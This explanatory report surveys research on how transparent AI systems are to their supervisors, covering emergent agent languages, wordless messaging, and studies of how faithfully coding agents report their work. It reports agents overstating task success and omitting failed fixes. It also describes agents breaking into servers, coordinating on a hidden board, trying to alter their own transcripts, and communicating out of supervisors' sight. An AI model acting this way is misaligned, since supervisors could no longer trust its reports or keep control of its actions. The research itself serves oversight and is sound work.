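The evidence is strongest for people who have to accept or reject a proposal. None of these studies found that more transparency made people's decisions less accurate. However, the review excluded technical reports, including Wright and colleagues' full account of the convoy experiments, so it may make transparency look somewhat safer than it is. Bhaskara's smaller review of five studies, including the convoy experiments, concluded that giving reasons generally improved performance but that further information didn't reliably add to the benefit.

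The type of task may explain why experiments disagree about whether reporting uncertainty helps. In an experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues, participants watched a simulated robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. The researchers paused the simulation and asked what the robot was doing, why, and what would happen next. Participants answered the last two kinds of question better when the display gave forecasts as well as reasons. Adding information about uncertainty brought no further improvement. These participants had no decision to make about the robot, whereas people in the base-defense experiments could use a statement of uncertainty to reject a plan.

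Forecasts don't always help either. In an earlier route-planning experiment, Wright and colleagues (2015) asked participants to guide a team of soldiers and a robot while saving fuel and battery power. Participants who saw reasons used less fuel than those who saw only the basic routes. But they used more fuel when the display also predicted how each route would affect the total than when it showed reasons without predictions. The reasons seem to have already given them the most useful information.

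The findings on speed conflict even among similar tasks. Some participants judged proposals faster with a more transparent display, some more slowly, and others took the same time. This may be because an explanation saves people from searching for information but takes time to read. Slower decisions may be worthwhile when someone is choosing a plan for the next hour, but not when a drone is about to hit a building.

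Van de Merwe and colleagues found that workload rose in only two of the studies, less often than researchers had feared. In one of the two, participants supervised a robot that reported what it detected and what it was doing, such as an obstacle on one side and a turn to the other. A longer version of the report added that the robot was turning to avoid a collision. This gave participants more to read but didn't improve their awareness or performance, probably because anyone could guess the reason for the turn.

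Skraaning and Jamieson ran three experiments with licensed nuclear operators. In the first two, displays showed what the automation was doing to individual pieces of equipment, and the operators responded faster to problems and reported less workload. Operators also reported better awareness when spoken messages explained why equipment had failed as well as what had failed.

In the third experiment, a program controlled much of the plant during a start-up, and separate screens showed what the program had done and was doing. Operators who had these screens showed no improvement in awareness or workload, noticed fewer problems in the plant, and checked less of its information. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators couldn't watch both the plant and the program, and that the new screens drew their attention away from the plant. A display about a machine can therefore make it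 harder to supervise what the machine is controlling.

In another study, airline pilots judged where to land aircraft that couldn't reach their planned destination. When a planning program explained its recommendations more fully, the pilots did less checking of their own. The explanations may have already answered their questions, or may have made the recommendations look more reliable than they were. Counting checks can't distinguish between these possibilities, so an experiment also needs to include some bad recommendations.

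Some disagreements probably come from how researchers measure awareness. One method is to pause a simulation and ask factual questions, as in the squad robot experiment. Another is to ask people to rate their own awareness. In a study of helicopters working with drones, transparency improved people's answers to the factual questions but not their ratings. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that such ratings may partly measure confidence. A supervisor can feel well informed after reading a fluent report but be unable to answer a question about it.

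Of the 17 studies, twelve used students or other members of the public, and only four used people with relevant experience, including two studies of ordinary drivers. Van de Merwe's later thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, helps address this shortage with an experiment on 34 ship navigators supervising a system that steers ships away from collisions. The design drew on interviews with navigators and observations of them at work. Transparency affected situation awareness and task performance but not mental workload, which is similar to the pattern in the review.

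### Limits of the experiments

None of these experiments lasted long enough to show what happens after months of routine supervision. In the convoy experiment, participants trained for an hour and a half and then completed three missions of about 30 minutes each. Even so, three people fell asleep and the researchers had to exclude them. A third of RoboLeader's recommendations were wrong, two every half hour, so participants were regularly reminded that it could fail. The operator in Tempe had completed the same route 73 times before the fatal crash, and an experiment with such frequent errors can't reproduce the complacency that this kind of experience encourages.

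The small groups also make a finding of "no difference" less conclusive than it sounds. Wright and colleagues calculated that 60 participants would give them about an 83% chance of detecting a medium-to-large effect. Smaller effects would be easier to miss, so a display could have increased workload somewhat without being detected. The studies that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed had between 10 and 176 participants, and some reported too few statistics for the reviewers to combine the results into a single estimate.

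The simulations also made some decisions easier than they would be at work. Participants in the convoy experiment had 15 seconds to acknowledge a recommendation, but the simulation then paused until they decided. In a real convoy, the vehicles would keep moving toward the hazard while the supervisor read the explanation. The experimenters also made sure each decision had a correct answer, which supervisors at work often can't count on.

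The most important limit is that the experimenters controlled what the machines reported. In Mercado and colleagues' experiment, the supporting information was always correct, even when the recommendation was wrong. Keeping this information correct is a good way to test whether a report is readable and sufficient, because nothing else varies, but it can't show what people do when the explanation itself is false. A false reason might be worse than none, because it could persuade a supervisor to accept a recommendation they would otherwise have checked.

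Supervisors of AI agents read reports that the agents write themselves and sometimes get wrong. The results for unmanned vehicles probably still apply to the form of these reports. A report should give a reason that the supervisor can compare with other information, state any doubt directly, and leave out details whose meaning the reader has to guess. A report in this form can still give a false reason, and a well-designed display may make it more persuasive.

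Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews with developers come closer to everyday work with AI agents. Some developers relied on passing tests, which resembles the overreliance in the convoy experiment but is easier to justify, since a test result is real evidence about part of the work. Interviews can reveal habits that a laboratory task would miss, but these interviews can't establish how often such habits lead people to accept bad work, because nobody gave the developers a known set of good and bad results to judge.

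Work reports are also much harder to judge than a choice between two routes. A coding agent may take dozens of actions before it asks a developer to accept the result, and a mistake in any of them could matter. An experiment closer to this situation would give developers finished tasks with known errors and vary the reports, some of which would have to be false. It would then measure which errors the developers found and how long they took.

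The error rates in such an experiment would need careful interpretation, because a supervisor can make a reliable machine's results worse. Suppose a program makes 100 recommendations, 95 of them good, and a supervisor performs as well as participants did with the fullest display in Mercado and colleagues' experiment. The supervisor would catch about four of the five bad recommendations but reject about ten of the good ones, making roughly 11 wrong decisions. Someone who accepted everything would make five. At these rates, accepting everything leads to fewer mistakes once more than about 88% of the recommendations are good.

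Real supervisors would probably reject fewer recommendations from a program they knew was usually right. Rejecting a good software change may waste an hour, while accepting a bad one may delete a database, so it could be reasonable to reject ten good changes to avoid accepting four bad ones. Where the two mistakes are about equally harmful, a supervisor would do better to check only the recommendations most likely to be wrong, which requires reports that show which ones are doubtful.

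## Experiments in which machines make their own language

In most of those experiments, designers had written the machine's messages, so the supervisors could at least read them. But machines also send messages to one another, and those don't have to be written for people. Researchers have found three separate problems with such messages, though press reports tend to treat the problems as one. Machines may use a code that people can't read, give ordinary words meanings that outsiders don't know, or exchange numbers instead of words.

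### The signaling game

Most of this research uses some form of the signaling game, which the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. A speaker sees an object and sends a message made of symbols that have no agreed meaning. A listener uses the message to guess which of several objects the speaker saw. If the guess is right, both players earn a reward. They play many rounds, and each can adjust to the other. Once the listener guesses right much more often than chance, the symbols have acquired meaning. Researchers call such a code an emergent language, because the players developed it themselves.

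In *From Signals to Structure* (Talebirad, Redman and colleagues, 2026), two copies of a small language model, GPT-5.4-mini, played 200 rounds. Each of the eight objects was red or blue, a circle or a square, and small or large. The listener chose from four candidates each round, so a random guess had a 25% chance of being right. In one version, each message was two letters from A to E, giving 25 possible messages.

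The reward depends only on the guess, so it doesn't favor a code that people can read. A perfect code gives each of the eight objects a different one of the 25 messages. More than 43 billion codes do this, and they all earn the same reward. Even if the players could use English, "small red circle" would earn no more reward than "DB".

Some experiments also reward short messages, which discourages players from using English. If a correct guess earns 1 point and each character subtracts 0.01, "small red circle" earns 0.84 and "DB" earns 0.98. The players lose no points if a supervisor can't understand their messages, because the supervisor isn't part of the game.

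### Codes made of parts

Some codes are much easier to learn than others. Here are two codes for the same four objects.

| Object | Regular code | Irregular code |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | AA | AA |
| Red square | AB | BB |
| Blue circle | BA | AB |
| Blue square | BB | BA |

In the regular code, the first letter always gives the color and the second gives the shape. In the irregular code, the first letter gives the shape, and the second gives a color that depends on the shape. For example, an A in second place means red for a circle and blue for a square.

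Researchers usually measure this difference with topographic similarity. For every pair of objects, they count how many features differ between the objects and how many letters differ between their messages, then calculate the correlation between the two counts. The correlation is high if similar objects have similar messages.

| Pair of objects | Features that differ | Letters that differ, regular code | Letters that differ, irregular code |
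|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle, red square | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Red circle, blue circle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red circle, blue square | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Red square, blue circle | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Red square, blue square | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue circle, blue square | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The topographic similarity is 1 for the regular code and −0.5 for the irregular one, yet both allow a perfect score. Of the 24 ways to assign these four messages to the four objects, eight have a similarity of 1 and 16 have a similarity of −0.5, so players who settled on one at random would get an irregular code two times out of three.

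A regular code still isn't readable to someone who doesn't know what the letters mean, but it is much easier to work out. If objects had three features with ten possible values each, a person would have to learn 30 parts of a regular code, whereas an irregular code might need a separate entry for each of the 1,000 objects.

The players in Talebirad and colleagues' experiment often succeeded without a regular code. In one version, both players could consult a shared table of the messages that had worked before. They guessed right 83% of the time in the last 50 rounds, but the topographic similarity was about zero. In another version, each player kept a private notebook. With 25 possible messages, these players reached 87%, but the topographic similarity was only about 0.1.

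Two other findings show why a dictionary of the messages could be unreliable. When the players had no notebook or table and could look back only 20 rounds, the speaker often used the same message for different objects. The listener could sometimes tell which object was meant because only one of them was among the four candidates, but a person reading only the messages couldn't have. Some speakers with notebooks also reassigned old messages to new objects partway through, so a dictionary from round 100 might have been wrong by round 150.

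The notebooks could have helped a supervisor. One speaker wrote "A=red, B=small, C=blue, D=circle, E=square", which is most of the key to its code. Talebirad and colleagues tested only one small model and ran most versions once, so the exact percentages may not hold for other agents.

Codes can become more regular as new players learn them. In *Searching for Structure* (2024), language models started with unstructured artificial languages, which gained some structure as the models used them and passed them on. Experiments with people have found similar results. But a code that is easier for another model to learn isn't necessarily readable to a supervisor.

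### Three results from 2017

In 2017, Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook trained two programs to bargain over books, hats and balls. The programs first learned from human negotiations and then practiced against each other to get better deals. Baronchelli recounts in *Neuralese in plain English* (2026) that the programs' messages began to diverge from human language when both learned from this practice. The researchers therefore kept one program fixed as a model of human dialogue and let only the other learn. A private code could no longer help the learning program get better deals, because its partner couldn't learn the code.

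According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026), the messages had become repetitive strings that scored well in the negotiation, and the researchers simply changed the training. News reports described this as Facebook shutting down an AI that had invented a secret language.

Satwik Kottur and colleagues studied a question-and-answer game in the same year. One program had to identify two features of an object, such as its color and shape, by questioning another program that could see it. When the programs had plenty of symbols, the answering program ignored the questions and used a separate signal for each whole object. This worked for the objects in training but often failed for new combinations of the same features. The programs developed a more regular code only when the researchers gave them few symbols and kept the answering program from remembering its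 earlier turns. The researchers concluded that a code resembling human language doesn't arise naturally from the need to cooperate.

In *Translating Neuralese*, Jacob Andreas and colleagues tried to translate the lists of numbers that their programs had learned to exchange, which they suggested calling "neuralese". No dictionary existed for these messages, so they matched each one to a human phrase that would have the same effect on a listener's beliefs. Suppose a message leads the listening program to believe that an object is equally likely to be a red circle or a red square. "The red one" is then a good translation, because it leaves a person with the same two possibilities. "The red circle" is a worse translation even if it is true, because it rules out the square.

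The method worked well enough for people and programs to play simple games together, including a driving game. It is less ambitious, and so more realistic, than the lossless translation that Zhou and colleagues later hoped for. But it requires records of people communicating in the same situations, and it can only match beliefs about possibilities the researchers have included. The translation would therefore leave out any part of a machine's message that concerned something outside the game.

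### Shorthand between language models

The 2017 programs changed their messages through training. A modern language model is already trained on English and can adopt a new convention within one conversation, without further training, so it is less obvious why it would stop using English.

Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *GlossoGen*, built a platform for such experiments. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026), a post by some of the researchers, describes a scenario in which a Veyru, a cube-shaped alien, has fallen ill on Earth. One agent is with the alien and can report its symptoms but knows nothing about Veyru medicine. The other is a doctor who must give instructions from a distance. The alien gets worse while they talk, so long messages put it at greater risk.

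The agents developed languages that people couldn't understand. The agents could recombine parts of these languages, including pieces of words, so the languages were more than lists of abbreviations. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that three conditions were essential: pressure to be efficient, strong models, and a "postmortem" stage in which the agents could agree on conventions. Weaker models didn't create a new language but could learn an existing one. New agents could learn a language just by using it.

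Teams of AI agents at work meet some of these conditions. Developers usually pay for each token (a word or piece of a word) that a model writes, and agents often leave notes for later sessions, which could serve as a kind of postmortem. But an ordinary software task rarely penalizes a long sentence as heavily as the alien's illness does. The experiment shows that strong models can develop such a language, but not how often they do so at work. It also suggests some precautions, such as not penalizing agents for the length of messages that a supervisor may need.

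Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, tested a milder form of pressure. A speaker described one of ten pictures, sometimes in a single word. When limited to one word, GPT-4o used an invented word for 14% of photographs, 46% of flags and 64% of pictures of simple shapes. When allowed two or more words, it invented almost none. Some of the invented words, such as "Surfdog", were easy to understand, but others, such as "blorple", weren't.

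Models that invented words didn't always communicate successfully. Pixtral, a smaller model, invented words for 75% of the flags, but its partner found the right flag only 9% of the time, slightly less than chance. Qwen invented no words, and its partner was right 70% of the time.

When Carmeli and colleagues asked GPT-4o to develop a concise language, it did better on the flags and photographs than it did with ordinary English. With about ten characters per flag, accuracy rose from 79% to 89%. A listener that hadn't been told about the new language did considerably worse, especially on the pictures of shapes, where its accuracy fell by 30 to 40 percentage points. A supervisor who came across these messages without explanation would be in a similar position.

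A supervisor can still read a compact code if its definitions are written down. In *When LLMs Develop Languages*, Pei, Huang and Wang (2026) had models invent symbol systems for solving problems, then kept and revised the ones that gave correct answers with few tokens. The models generated a third to a sixth as many tokens as when reasoning in ordinary language, with similar accuracy. Each system came with a written card listing its symbols, grammar and rules of use. The models need the card as input, which offsets some of the saving, but a supervisor can read it too. These systems resemble the published codes that drones and spacecraft use, but a model wrote the definitions, and someone would have to check that it follows them.

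Researchers have also linked invented words to things people can examine. *没有人类教授语言，没有预设交流规则，AI智能体可自发形成一套词汇体系* (张, 2026), a report in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes agents that developed vocabularies for 37 datasets, from the chemistry of wine to planets outside the solar system. Each word corresponded to a typical pattern in the sensor data, so people could analyze what it referred to. In *Lexical discovery in unknown environments orchestrated by Large Language Models* (2026), five agents coined words for five unfamiliar objects, and the researchers connected these words to English descriptions. Both methods work best for names of things that the researchers can also observe, and it would be harder to determine the meaning of a word for a plan or a reason.

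Another solution is to include a person in the game. Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of people, pairs of language models, and mixed pairs. All of them developed vocabularies that worked, though those that suited models differed slightly from those that suited people. Carmeli and colleagues note that the mixed pairs' conventions were closer to human ones. The method resembles Facebook's fixed partner, but it takes up human time that delegating to agents was meant to save.

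### Familiar words with local meanings

Supervisors can at least tell that an unreadable code needs translation, but they may get no warning if agents use a familiar English word in an unfamiliar sense.

Baronchelli and colleagues had populations of ten agents play a guessing game with six indistinguishable objects. Agents running on Qwen used words such as "red" and "green" to label the objects, which had no color. In a follow-up with 20 new populations, the researchers measured how often two agents used the same word for an object in the last 20 rounds. Agents from the same population did so 63% of the time, compared with 16% for agents from different populations, even after the researchers matched the objects across populations to maximize agreement.

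The gap between the two figures means that the words had not kept a common meaning. "Red" had come to name one object in one population and a different object, or none, in another. Even within a population, two agents chose different words more than a third of the time. Objects with no features are an extreme case, because they give ordinary words nothing to describe. At work, the usual meaning of a word like "test" would probably limit how far it could shift.

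The meanings can still shift enough to matter. Baronchelli and colleagues followed newly coined names through 2.56 million messages from simulated worlds and from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found that most names stayed local. In one simulated town, agents called a claim a "clean null" if they had tested it properly and found no effect. One of them later built a tool for grading work that included CLEAN_NULL as a possible result. A supervisor who saw that result would need to know what qualified as a proper test, much as the reader of a "completed" status needs to know what an agent checked.

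The company Emergence reported many such phrases from its own simulated towns. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) explain that they built the simulation platform because most tests of agents last minutes or hours, while some changes in behavior take much longer to appear. The second experiment lasted 16 days and had eight worlds with ten agents each. Seven worlds each used a single model, and the eighth used a mixture. The agents had jobs, money, votes, reputations and more than 120 software tools.

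Fernández de Lis (2026), in *AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out*, reports how many messages the researchers couldn't understand.

| Model in the world | Messages the researchers couldn't understand |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Up to about 55% |
| GPT-5.5 | Up to about 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Over 40% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | Up to about 20% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max and Mistral Medium 3.5 | Below 5% for almost the whole experiment |

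The Gemini, GPT and Claude figures rose sharply within the first few days. The world running on Grok 4.3 collapsed on the fourth day.

The researchers worked out what some of the phrases meant. In the Claude world, "name-first" meant taking responsibility for a claim by attaching one's name to it, and agents used it 1,065 times. In the mixed world, "cold read" meant a check by someone with no stake in the result, and it appeared 1,472 times. A reader who knows these meanings can decode an odder sentence, in which a Claude agent described a document that had improved through three independent reviews as "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time".

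SmarterArticles argues from such examples that the language is compressed English rather than a cipher, and that readers can recover its parts. This seems right for "cold read" but less convincing for "demurrage plus oral memory equals a valve that can't be ghosted". Demurrage is a charge for holding on to an asset, and "ghosted" is slang for being ignored, but a reader who knows both words still can't tell what the valve is or what the agent proposes to do about it.

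The percentages are also hard to interpret. A newcomer to a hospital ward or a software company might also fail to understand a large share of the staff's messages, so a fair comparison would test reviewers who had studied a glossary. Each model had only one world to itself, so some of the difference between Gemini and Mistral could come from a few phrases that happened to catch on early. As of September 2026, Emergence had not released the full transcripts, and outside researchers couldn't repeat the analysis.

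Phrases can spread among agents without any agent planning a language. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (2026) examines 1,201 usernames that agents chose on a wiki, such as OpenAIResearchHelperMay08. Of the 4,128 pieces that made up these names, only 256 (6%) had not appeared in an earlier name. If about a fifth of the last 30 names included "Scout", about a fifth of new agents used it too. Copying could spread a misleading term as well as a useful one. City St George's reports in *Groups AI agents spontaneously form own social norms without human help* that, in an earlier experiment by Baronchelli's group, a small committed minority could shift a whole population of agents toward a new name.

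### Messages made of numbers

In *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025) connected language models so that the models could pass their internal numbers directly to one another without using words. In one arrangement, four agents worked on a problem in turn as planner, critic, refiner and solver.

Normally, a language model turns its numbers into a token at each step and reads that token back in. In this system, the agent skips the token and feeds an adjusted version of the numbers back into itself, for up to 80 steps. It then passes the next agent its cache, which stores the numbers it has calculated about the problem and its own reasoning. Only the last agent writes in words. The caches are neuralese in the strict sense because they contain no words.

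Across nine sets of test questions, the wordless teams were on average 4 to 4.3 times as fast as similar teams that used text, and generated 70.8% to 83.7% fewer tokens. They were also 2.8% to 4.6% more accurate. The 14.6% accuracy gain cited in press reports compares the wordless team with a single model working alone.

Zou and colleagues also tried keeping words in only one part of the process. The table gives the accuracy of one model, Qwen3-8B, on three sets of questions.

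| How agents reason | How they pass on their work | School math | Programming | Medical exams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | Words | 92.3% | 69.5% | 75.0% |
| Words | Numbers | 90.1% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| Numbers | Words, from the last 128 tokens only | 85.5% | 66.4% | 65.9% |
| Numbers | Numbers | 93.8% | 74.6% | 75.3% |

Both compromises did worse than using words throughout. The 128-token limit made the test of one of them harsh, but in these results accuracy improved only when both stages gave up readable text. The improvement is small for math and medicine, so the main attraction is speed.

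The researchers added a "debug mode" to help people find errors. In this mode, each agent writes a text answer alongside its wordless one, using the same instructions and cache. In one problem, a doll cost as much as three action figures, but in its text the refiner also added the price of a toy car. The final answer was $54 instead of $50, too high by exactly the price of the car.

In a test on 100 math problems, the text was correct in 77 of the 80 cases where the final answer was right, and contained errors in 18 of the 20 where it was wrong. Errors in the text are therefore a useful warning sign. These results don't prove that the text gives the content of the wordless message, because a hard problem could cause separate mistakes in both. The cache may also have held something the text left out, which would matter more for an agent with access to a live database than for one doing school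 math.

The experiment used fairly small models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and the agents needed matching internal structures, so agents from different companies couldn't simply be connected this way. This barrier may not last, because *The Latent Space* (2026), a survey of such methods, lists communication between different families of models as one of the field's aims.

### The "secret language" outside the laboratory

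News stories have used the phrase "secret language" for two different problems. Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) was about the Emergence towns, where agents wrote mostly in English words. Scribner's *What to know about neuralese, the secret language only AI understands* (2026) was about exchanges of numbers rather than words. Fernández de Lis's headline also gives the agents a purpose, to shut people out. The phrases in the article don't support this, since "name-first" and "cold read" seem to have helped agents settle who was responsible and whether a claim was sound. The article also reports deliberate deception in the towns, but an agent can deceive people in plain English.

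Agents have developed shared terms outside controlled experiments too. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, according to an investigation that Baronchelli cites. They used names such as RESETWATCH, for a system that recorded when their environment was reset, and HOLD and VETO, for attempts to pause or block actions. These words are fairly easy to understand, but the exchanges were secret because the board was hidden. Some agents looked into how to alter or delete their own transcripts.

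*Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes another case, in which agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's left 18,000 posts on a German message board while working on a web search task. Clark calls this the agents' own communication system, but communicating in a new place doesn't require a new language, and a supervisor who found the board might have been able to read the posts.

Evidence for wordless messages outside the laboratory is weaker. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned in December 2026 that agents were already communicating in neuralese, but Scribner notes that he didn't specify which agents or how widespread the practice was. Agents that can only exchange text can't start using Zou and colleagues' method on their own, because a developer has to connect the models' caches. A company can therefore decide not to build such a system, and Microsoft's draft code of conduct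 rules it out.

Local meanings can develop in any long exchange of ordinary text, so a ban on wordless messages wouldn't prevent them. A spelling checker can flag "blorple" but not "clean null", which a quick human review might also miss. Baronchelli recommends reading agents' words alongside their actions. If an agent reports a clean null, a supervisor can check the execution log for the test that came before it and ask the agent what it would have counted as a failure.

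## How much coding agents tell the people they work for

By 2026, researchers could compare coding agents' reports with thousands of execution logs from sessions that developers had made public. Three groups used these logs to find out how well agents describe their work. A fourth ran agents on a set of software faults and compared each agent's report with what it had done.

On average, reports mention only about 9% of an agent's actions, but someone who reads only the reports can answer 52% of questions about the work. The researchers found at least one unfaithful claim in 37% of reports and none in the rest.

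Suppose an agent takes 59 actions, then reports that it found the fault in the login code, changed one file, added a test, and that all the tests pass. But it ran only the new test, and an earlier fix had failed. The report's four claims leave out nearly all of the 59 actions. A reader can work out roughly what changed, but not that the earlier fix failed. The claim that all the tests pass is also false. The 9% figure measures how much reports mention, the 52% how much a reader can work out, and the 37% whether the claims are true. A report can do well on one measure and badly on another.

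### How many actions a report mentions

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of real work with coding agents. They treated the agent's last message in each session as its report, used a language model to split it into claims, and matched each claim to at most one action in the log. Omission is the share of actions that no claim matches. For a log L and a report R,

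Om(L, R) = 1 − |{a ∈ L : some claim in R matches a}| / |L|

where |L| is the number of actions in the log, and the top of the fraction counts the actions that at least one claim matches.

The median session had 59 actions, and the median report had four claims. Four claims can match at most four actions, so a report of that length on a session of that length omits at least 55 of the 59 actions, or 93%. Across the 5,115 sessions with usable records, reports omitted an average of 90.6% of the actions and mentioned about one in eleven. The average is a little below 93% because a few claims can cover a larger share of the actions in a short session.

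Most of this result therefore follows from the reports being short. The matching rule also gives no extra credit for summarizing. If an agent truthfully writes "I read all 30 files in the folder", the formula counts one action, although the reader has learned about 30. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich point out that the model that did much of the matching was lenient and may have erred in the other direction by counting mentions that weren't there.

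Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also gave a language model each report by itself and asked it to list the agent's actions by type, such as reading, writing or running commands. They told it not to add steps just because an agent would probably have taken them. They compared its list with the log using the F1 score, which is twice the number of matching entries divided by the combined length of the two lists. The average was 0.20, which they describe as recovering about a fifth of the log.

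This score also depends on length. A reader who correctly listed seven actions from a log of 59 would recover only 12% of the log and score 14/66, or 0.21. Because the list contains only types of action, even a perfect score wouldn't show which files the agent had changed.

Sparse reports did little to predict whether the developer would later change or remove the agent's code. Omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where that happened than in the others, so a supervisor who chose which work to check by looking for unusually thin reports would do little better than chance.

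### Whether reports follow the plan

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested Suchman's argument that accounts of work are tidier than the work itself. They turned each agent's plan, log and report into a sequence of action types. They then calculated how much of the report's sequence appears in the same order in the plan, and subtracted how much appears in the same order in the log. A positive result means the report is closer to the plan than to the log.

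For example, an agent might plan to read, edit and test, but read, edit, read and edit again without testing. If it reports that it read, edited and tested, all three reported steps appear in the plan but only two appear in the log, so the result is 3/3 − 2/3, or about 0.33.

Agents dropped an average of 27.7% of their planned steps. Their reports didn't generally lean toward the plan, since the median score was zero and only 38.7% of sessions had a positive score, meaning a lean toward the plan. But reports leaned more toward the plan as the work departed further from it (correlation 0.55). When the departure was greatest, reports typically resembled the abandoned plan more than the log.

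Part of this pattern follows from how the result is calculated. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan. Any part of the report that matches the plan must then also match the log, so the result can't be positive. A report can match the plan more closely than the log only if the agent has departed from the plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich adjusted for the lengths of the three sequences, which barely changed their estimate, but this doesn't remove the limit. They could have tested how much the limit matters by substituting reports from unrelated sessions. Their finding fits Suchman's argument but supports it less strongly than the correlation suggests.

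### What a reader can work out

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, tested more directly what a reader can learn from reports. Their method, CTXGAP, used 37 real faults in Python software as tasks. Agents received the same four instructions for each task: investigate without changing anything, fix the fault, run tests and report the result, and assess the remaining risk.

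After each stage, a language model picked out facts from the full record and wrote questions about them, such as which test scripts the agent had created and what each one did. The same model then tried to answer the questions using different parts of the record, and a judge gave each answer full, half or no credit. The main results cover 4,799 questions.

| What the reader had | Average length in characters | Score |
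|---|---|---|
| Latest report only | 2,565 | 23.9% |
| All reports so far | 6,564 | 52.0% |
| Full terminal record (the text visible on the developer's screen) | 25,477 | 73.6% |
| Full context without the agent's reasoning | 107,388 | 89.0% |
| Full context | 167,389 | 92.7% |

The reports contained about 4% as much text as the full context but allowed the reader to answer more than half of the questions. Someone who returned at the end and read only the latest report would have learned much less.

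The terminal record added 21.5 points but was almost four times as long as the reports. The model read all of it, which a busy developer probably wouldn't do. Even with the record, a gap of 19 points remained, partly because terminals shorten long outputs.

Xu and colleagues also copied the sessions and put the questions to the agents themselves, which scored 93.6%. The agents could therefore have supplied most of the missing facts, but left them out of their reports. A supervisor can get most of these facts by asking, but one who doesn't know that an earlier fix failed has no reason to ask about it.

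The reader often couldn't recover a fact even when a report mentioned it. Two people examined 195 facts that the reader had failed to recover. They estimated that for 55% to 59% of the lost information, the reports mentioned the subject but gave too little detail, and that the reports didn't mention another 34% to 42% at all. In one case, an agent working on Django, a toolkit for building websites, reported that it had tested its fix with a fake version of a database program. It had written two scripts with different purposes, but a reader couldn't have known this from the report.

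Xu and colleagues then tried adding text to the reports. Another brief mention of the same matter didn't improve the answers. Evidence from the log raised scores by about 19 points compared with a brief mention, but the researchers knew the correct answers when they chose this evidence. The results agree with the experiments on human supervisors, in which a detail helped only if people could tell what it meant for their decision.

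### Which omissions matter

Sheridan and Hennessy's standard is that a report should contain only what a particular decision needs. By that standard, most omissions are harmless or even helpful, but an omission matters if the missing fact could have changed the decision.

In one case from CTXGAP, an agent working on pytest, a program for testing software, wanted to compare its fix with the original code. It saved its changes and restored the old files, but its command then failed before any tests ran. The agent put its changes back and repeated the comparison successfully. Its reports gave the final results but left out the failed attempt, which most developers probably wouldn't have needed to know about.

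In a Django task, an agent discovered that its fix could make sites with certain custom user accounts crash with an error, instead of logging the user out, when someone changed their password and then visited from another device. The agent's reports didn't explain this. A developer deciding whether to release the fix would need to know about it, but CTXGAP weights a harmless omission the same as a dangerous one of the same general type.

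To find out whether the gap came mostly from trivial questions, Xu and colleagues had two language models label 200 of the questions by whether the answer would help a supervisor choose the next step, assess progress or assess risk. Both models labeled 125 of them relevant. On these, the reader scored 55.3% from the reports and 91.4% from the full context, a gap of 36 points. The gap for the whole sample was 39 points, so leaving out the other questions made little difference.

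In this sample, the reports did worse on questions that the models labeled irrelevant, scoring about 37%. The researchers don't treat this as a finding, because the sample had a different mixture of questions from the main test, and correcting for that reversed the difference under one model's labels. The lower score therefore may not mean that agents select the more important facts. The labels are also language models' opinions, and working supervisors might have chosen other questions.

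A successful fix didn't guarantee an informative report. In 30 of the 37 tasks, the final version passed tests that the agent hadn't seen. But on the last set of questions, the reader scored only 57% when working from the reports, compared with 92% when working from the full context, even though the agents had just been asked about remaining risks.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether supplying facts that an agent had left out could change a supervisor's instructions, using a language model as the supervisor. The model changed its next instruction 19 percentage points more often when they gave it a missing fact than when they repeated one it already had. The evidence that the new instructions used the missing fact was weaker. Nobody has yet measured how often such omissions lead human supervisors to make bad decisions, which would be the best guide to how much more agents should report.

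### How often reports are untrue

An omission leaves a supervisor uninformed, but a false claim can also stop them from looking further. To estimate how common false or unsupported claims are, Yang and colleagues randomly sampled 500 SWE-chat sessions and took one report from each where possible. They had 435 reports left after removing unsuitable ones. One researcher compared each report with the record of the work that preceded it, and another checked the result.

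The researchers found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports, or 37.24%. Of these, 62 had one, 43 had two, and 57 had three or more. They didn't count a claim as unfaithful if they couldn't settle it from the records, so the true share may be higher.

The share of individual claims that were unfaithful is smaller. The error rates that Yang and colleagues give for FaithDetector, their program for finding unfaithful claims, imply that 484 of the 2,356 claims with a clear answer were unfaithful, or about one in five. Because a typical report makes several claims, an agent can make mostly faithful claims and still produce many reports that contain an unfaithful one.

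The researchers sorted 339 unfaithful claims by agents into four categories, with some claims in more than one. The claims came from a separate set of cases in which a user had challenged a claim and the agent had admitted the problem.

| Category | Claims | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 | 69.3% | An agent raised a search limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see everything, but the page still asked for 100 |
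| Misreported observations | 45 | 13.3% | An agent reported adding an explanatory label in seven places, but in one it had only prepared the code |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 | 12.4% | An agent stated that a program doesn't print its closing message in a trial run, but the user had a trial run that contained it |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 | 8.3% | An agent reported that a fix was already in a pull request, which had closed over an hour before the fix existed |

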